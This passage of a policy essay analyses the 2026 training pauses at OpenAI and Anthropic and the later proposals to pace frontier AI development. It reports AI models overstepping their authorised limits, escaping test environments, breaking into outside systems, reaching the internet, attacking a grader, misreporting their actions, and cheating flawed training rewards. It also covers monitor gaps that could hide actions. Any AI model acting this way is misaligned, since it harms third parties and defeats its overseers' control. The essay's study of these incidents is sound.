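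Anthropic also let METR publish the finding of a doubled pace shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. This is weak evidence of candour, because rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm regulators. Internal records would be stronger evidence of motive if they showed whether safety staff or commercial staff had asked for each redaction. The company's conduct after competitors had found the same methods would also be stronger evidence. Secrecy could no longer prevent acceleration at that point, so a company concerned only with acceleration would let METR restore the missing passages.

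The best evidence that a company keeps its methods secret for safety would be that it also limits its own use of them. A company that hides such methods but uses them at full speed behaves as it would if it cared only about its lead. If Anthropic thinks the causes of its speed-up are too dangerous to reveal, it has reason to limit its own use of them, and limits that put it at a real disadvantage would be hard to explain commercially. Its 14-day wait before new models work on their successors is a small step of this kind.

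## The training pauses of summer 2026 and which risks they answered

In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted training runs, internal use of models and a planned release, mostly because a model had gone beyond what its developer allowed. The speed of progress was among their reasons, but never the main one. Anthropic's later 14-day wait, by contrast, applies to every new frontier model, even one with no known fault.

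### What set them off

The first case involved an OpenAI model trained to work alone for long periods, which had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that during limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that checks a whole session instead of one action at a time.

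Also in July, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run.

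OpenAI raised a separate concern on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met its "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks. If the two-week pause began on 20 July, it had ended by then, so Astra's abilities can help explain the longer hold on the largest run but not the pause itself.

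Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August. All four happened during cyber evaluations in which the models ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic described its response at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

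The remaining cases were OpenAI's. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model in training reached the internet, although its developers had meant to block its access. Eight days later, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor.

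The table classifies each stoppage by its trigger and by what the company required before restarting.

| What stopped | Stated trigger | How long | What continued | Condition for restarting | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of the long-horizon model, before 20 July | Unwanted actions outside its limits | Length not given; limited use resumed several weeks before 20 July | Not stated | New safeguards had to catch the earlier failures in replays | Misalignment |
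| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, after the July break-in | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Product work and some research | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Misalignment |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident, Astra's cyber ability and rapid internal progress | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements, more evidence of alignment | Mainly misalignment, partly misuse and acceleration |
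| OpenAI: Astra work that missed new security rules, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Many tasks still stopped on 18 August | Astra work that met the rules | Each task had to meet the rules | Misuse and misalignment |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, August | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks; some still stopped on 31 August | Other training | Automatic real-time blocking, and manual review for some | Misalignment |
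| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, September | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, to 1 October | By implication, work with weaker models | The gap closed, and further attempts to break out | Misalignment |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | It exceeded its authorisation and misreported its actions | No new date | Not stated | Meeting OpenAI's standard for release | Misalignment |

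### Sorting the reasons

Misuse was a major concern only in the pause on Astra work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. No customer had access to Astra on 7 August, so stopping internal work could not protect anyone from misuse by ordinary users. It could protect against thieves who might steal the model and against unauthorised actions by Astra itself.

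As OpenAI prepared to release Astra, the concern became misuse by customers. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

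In the misalignment cases, the unwanted behaviour came with a useful ability. OpenAI wrote that the long-horizon model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but also led it to keep trying when it met a restriction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to "laziness" on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. If she is right, more capable models will keep showing such faults, and developers should expect to pause again.

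None of the pauses responded to acceleration alone. The hold on the largest run comes closest, because that run had not failed. OpenAI delayed a large step up in training until it had better evidence that its safeguards would work, and named "rapid progress in our internal research" among its reasons. *Pacing our model development*, an item in OpenAI's policy newsletter, says the company was slowing some of its most advanced runs "to accelerate work on safeguards". The delay responded to acceleration risk as well as to a fault, although OpenAI imposed it only after an incident.

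### How haste produced faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of spring 2026 shows how speed can cause misalignment inside a single company. In reinforcement learning, models train in environments, which are sets of practice tasks with software that grades the results. If the grading has a flaw, a model can earn a reward by cheating, and training then reinforces the cheating. By that spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than its systems could check them.

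In April the company imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to the environments used in its main training runs. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and reinstated those only after fixing them. But it later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer.

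To find out what such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task. The same model had not behaved as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can cause this kind of behaviour, but it does not establish that they caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic suggests only that they may have contributed.

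If they did, the incidents count as misalignment because of their last step, but they happened partly because Anthropic built training material faster than it could check it. Pausing the affected environments dealt with the existing faults. Preventing new ones would also require Anthropic to produce environments more slowly or check them much faster.

### Stopping for a fault and slowing the pace

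Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which requires coordination and verification. Individual companies made all of the summer's decisions to pause. Each could resume training, at its old speed or a higher one, once it judged the fault fixed, whereas a limit on speed would still apply after every known fault had been fixed.

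In the worked example of the unprotected gap, a capability is four years away and its safeguards need five. Stopping all capability work for two weeks while safeguard work continues as usual shrinks the one-year gap by two weeks. Slowing capability work by a tenth throughout shrinks it by more than five months. But the slower pace would not fix a hole in a test environment, so it cannot replace a stop for repairs.

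A short pause can achieve more than its length suggests if a company uses it to move people onto safeguards. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new product features.

Repairs can also slow a company after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference (running a trained model) it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could run about a sixth less of that inference. The effect on overall progress is smaller, since training also uses chips for other work, and it would fade if monitoring needed less computing power or OpenAI bought more chips.

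### The end of the September pause

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, ending its September pause, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which matches a count from the incident on 20 September. The wider pause began after OpenAI stopped the affected run, so it lasted somewhat less than 11 days. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved.

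The incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter requirements. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause the activity if they cannot clear a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was highest-priority, staff took much longer than the procedure allowed.

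Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed by its monitors, which does not mean that no way remained.

Outsiders could not confirm that the repairs were complete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI itself set the condition for restarting, decided that it had met it, and told the public three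 weeks later.

### Whether the frontier slowed down

The pauses delayed some work. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A White House official said the company had told the administration it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The length of that delay is unknown because OpenAI had not published a release date. Astra was available by the end of September, and OpenAI had planned to release its successor in October, which suggests that the August pauses did not set the company's schedule back very far.

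The best capability data is for Anthropic, whose models from July to October stayed on the faster trend that METR had found. This is only weak evidence that the August pause had no effect, because much of the training may have taken place before it. The effect would also be too small to detect. A complete two-week stop lowers a year's average pace by about 4 per cent, which would reduce METR's main estimate of the speed-up from 1.9 to about 1.83, well within its margin of error. For OpenAI, the published comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol measure how much better one model is than the other, but not the rate of progress before and after the pauses.

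Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly gained on the other. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Yet Anthropic had probably halted some of its own higher-risk training by then, because by 31 August it had resumed most of that training after a halt of several weeks. Each company slowed part of its work without a promise from the other to do the same. The race models predict that this is easiest when a company loses little by stopping, and these pauses were short and partial.

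Other competitors are harder to assess. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) thought in August that the frontier was more or less paused, with Google behind again and Microsoft and Amazon content to let others lead. This is a columnist's impression and isn't backed by measurements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Chinese models that anyone can download were closing the gap, so a longer pause might have lost the American companies more of their lead.

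Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for the pauses, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to control spending before going public. Such a shortage could explain why OpenAI postponed its largest run, but not why it stopped individual tasks until they met security rules.

The stoppages also differed in how much they could slow AI-driven acceleration. OpenAI acknowledged in a September post that its summer pause "did not halt all research". In August it had written that, right after the July break-in, it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. AI agents need those abilities to do research for the company, but OpenAI restored limited code execution "fairly quickly". In September it paused all use of its most capable models with tools, leaving its researchers without their best AI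 assistants for up to 11 days. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra restricted only customers, unless OpenAI also limited staff use.

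## The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier together

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to stop work and when to restart. Between June and September, leaders and staff of the frontier companies also proposed that the whole field slow down together. By early December the companies had let in some outside evaluators and signed a voluntary accord, but no agreement limited how fast any of them could develop AI.

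### From an offer in June to a petition in July

In June, OpenAI called for an international body and Anthropic made a conditional offer. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Nobody had a system for verifying that companies had stopped, so the offer did not yet require anything of Anthropic beyond the verification work it promised.

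Companies that accepted such an offer might also break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had described.

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry. Siegler reported that other AI leaders had endorsed it. Testing before release could delay a launch, but it would do little about AI-driven acceleration if the company could use the untested model internally.

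The plan may already have been blocked. Aditya Sinha writes in his New Indian Express column, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI phoned President Donald Trump in August and killed a "proposed self-regulator", arguing that it would entrench the top three companies. Sinha doesn't name the body, but Hassabis's is the most likely candidate.

At the end of July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They left open whether anyone should use those tools to slow down, which probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about much else, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI,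 and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge has some value in a race where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. But signing requires little of the signer, and an employee who signs cannot commit their employer.

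### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He wanted companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked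 computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models available then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for alignment research.

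Soares argued the opposite in 2023, writing that existing models already offered alignment researchers many years of work. Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will always be better research material than this year's. It supports slowing down now only because he thinks the dangerous capabilities are close.

Gaining an extra year or two would require a large slowdown. If the swarm that Amodei fears counts as a critical level and is 6 to 12 months away at the present pace, gaining one year means slowing to between a third and a half of that pace, and gaining two means slowing to between a fifth and a third. Amodei promised that progress would "still seem fast", which could be true only because the present pace is so high.

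### His three measures

The first measure is to embed outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access similar to employees'. They would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

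The second is coordination within democratic countries, in which companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and requires government support, and Sinha reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Amodei considered regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those that would not cooperate voluntarily. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes the passage to attack it.

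The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. According to Sinha, Amodei set out four levels of agreement, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Amodei also wanted to preserve the American lead through controls on chip exports, tighter security, and action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

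### Who agreed and who refused

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. His position is weaker than Amodei's because withholding capabilities would not limit AI-driven acceleration. Hassabis also expressed support, but none of the three specified a rate, as Sinha points out.

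Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had opposed the self-regulator in August, if Sinha's account is right. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers train on, so it has a direct interest in how fast they expand. Parekh (2026), in the second part of *AI*, places Huang and Amodei on opposite sides of the disputes over China and open models, which anyone can download and run.

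The reaction in China was hostile too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the charge that the proposal was a "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. He also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The criticism has some basis, because the proposal asks China to cooperate on safety while calling for measures to keep it behind.

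On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal penalties. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocates steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord therefore covers part of his first measure, the one that would not slow AI development. Amodei also welcomed the Trump administration's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

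### What has happened since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and its main step towards Amodei's first measure was giving METR access in October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for their commitments but found that neither has delivered full employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas AI companies invite and contract their own evaluators and keep the power to redact. He also notes that David Sacks, a critic of the plan, has complained that METR and Anthropic share investors and staff. A public agency could employ the evaluators instead, though it would have to compete with the companies for people who understand frontier training.

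In November Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offered a way to measure what the companies might limit. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to take models past a set score until they could understand and monitor the models' behaviour well enough, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

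log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next, and *N* is the number of fragments. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would score 1.39. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its newest models below 0.8.

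A limit on perplexity could cover gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss, but it applies to a model's first stage of training, on text, and misses what later training adds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training, including the training that produced reasoning models, and a perplexity limit would have allowed nearly all of it. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into fragments, which makes companies hard to compare. Pachocki did not name a first threshold. Still, OpenAI published figures that help competitors judge its position, and said the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this drawback.

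On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a company from releasing a model, or even from training or using it internally, if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

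In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

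The legal speed limit would therefore provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from the power to block dangerous models. Lifland thinks Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only 2 or 3 days, because other research continues. Amodei called the postponement "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because a company can lose its place in the market by waiting six weeks, even if the wait barely changes when the field reaches a given capability.

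### What the companies tell investors

Anthropic told investors in its October filing for a share offering that pacing has to be industry-wide. This is consistent with Amodei's essays, but it means shareholders should not expect the company to slow down much on its own. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it depends on AI-driven research, which a waiting period restricts. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is compatible with pacing if the safeguards come first, but it gives staff a deadline even if the safeguards are not ready.

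Google's conduct also fits poorly with Hassabis's endorsement. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. These releases give competitors little reason to believe that Google is holding back, although they are an unreliable guide to the pace of research because a company can launch several versions of work it finished earlier.

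Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's calls for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share offering days before the June offer. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic currently leads the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead.

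Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect these measures to hurt the company much.

### Whether China would gain

Chinese companies would soon take the lead if they kept their present pace while American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies 6 to 7 months behind, so an American slowdown that delayed dangerous capabilities by a year would more than erase the American lead.

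The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that China would keep its pace. It estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt proven methods, and benefit from leaks and theft, so they have less to copy if American models improve more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for starting with American rules before any treaty. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the computing power or AI assistance that American companies use for research would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it.

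This reply works for a moderate slowdown. Chinese companies can still copy what American companies have already built, so the lack of new models would not fully slow them until they had nearly caught up. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China insisted on racing. Amodei rejects a pause because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

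Sinha discusses a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how harmful losing control of AI would be, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, or both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei assumes this last case and tries to solve it with export controls. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might therefore do more to change Chinese policy than another chip ban, though export controls could still allow time to present that evidence.

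The danger of a Chinese lead also has to be weighed against the dangers of racing to stay ahead. Racing carries the risks of war and loss of control that Rendall and colleagues describe, and it may push China to go faster, as *Against racing to AGI* argues.

### Whether anyone could check

Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a company or country that secretly continued training could take the lead. Sinha compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Satellites could count the missiles that SALT capped, but outside observers cannot measure a rate of self-improvement, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions.

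METR could give only a very uncertain estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, even from inside the company, so a treaty that set a numerical cap on the rate of progress would invite disputes about whether a party had exceeded it. Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

The waiting period avoids part of this difficulty because an evaluator with access to a company's records could check which models its researchers use and when each one finished training, without estimating how fast the company is progressing. Someone would still have to decide which new models are "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps. Such checks could work within the United States if the law required companies to open their records. They would not work in China without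 an agreement, which the Chinese government has shown no sign of wanting, so verification is much harder for Amodei's third measure than for his first two.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei takes the harm of delay seriously. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, faster progress might save many people who would die during a delay of a year or two.

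A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe enough to make up for the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years unless a catastrophe ended them all at the start. A one-year delay loses about 2 per cent of the total, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points or more. A two-year delay has to lower it by about 4 points. People who are already seriously ill would judge differently, because they lose the most from a delay and may not live to enjoy the safer decades.

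Slower AI development would delay some benefits more than others. Companies could keep selling existing models, and hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for them. Anthropic observed in June that no amount of intelligence reveals what a drug does over decades of use. When clinical trials take up most of the time needed to develop a cure, a model that arrives a year later may delay the cure by much less than a year.

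*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) goes further and argues that pacing serves progress: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The events of the summer partly support this. A model that escapes its test environment can stop research for weeks, and a worse accident could lead governments to impose a much longer halt. But the pauses of 2026 were brief, so a company that rushed and occasionally stopped to fix problems may still have moved faster than one that kept to a steady limit. Rao's argument is much stronger if accidents get worse as models improve.

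### Whether pacing protects the leaders

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, since established companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones cannot. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. A rule requiring certification at each level of capability would also tend to keep companies in the order they held when it took effect.

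A joint slowdown could protect the leading AI companies from competition even if they mean well. If all frontier companies agreed to train fewer large models, each could save billions on chips while selling what it already had, and none would fear losing customers to a better product. This is why such agreements raise antitrust concerns. But a limit that applies only to models beyond the frontier restrains the leaders first and leaves smaller companies free to catch up. Whether it protects incumbents depends on where legislators set the threshold and how much they demand from companies below it.

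Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need no permission to slow down, and that liability already makes companies pay for misaligned systems. Sinha replies that the Hugging Face attack harmed a third party rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers had no reason to punish OpenAI by leaving. Courts can award damages to third parties, but only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Amodei fears. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and thinks states should be free to pass safety rules stricter than those in any federal law.

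Freedom Bunker reported a different objection to the November plan from Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video startup. He argued that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. Amodei had proposed a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but a process does not guarantee that officials will be competent or honest. Congress will decide the details, and Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.
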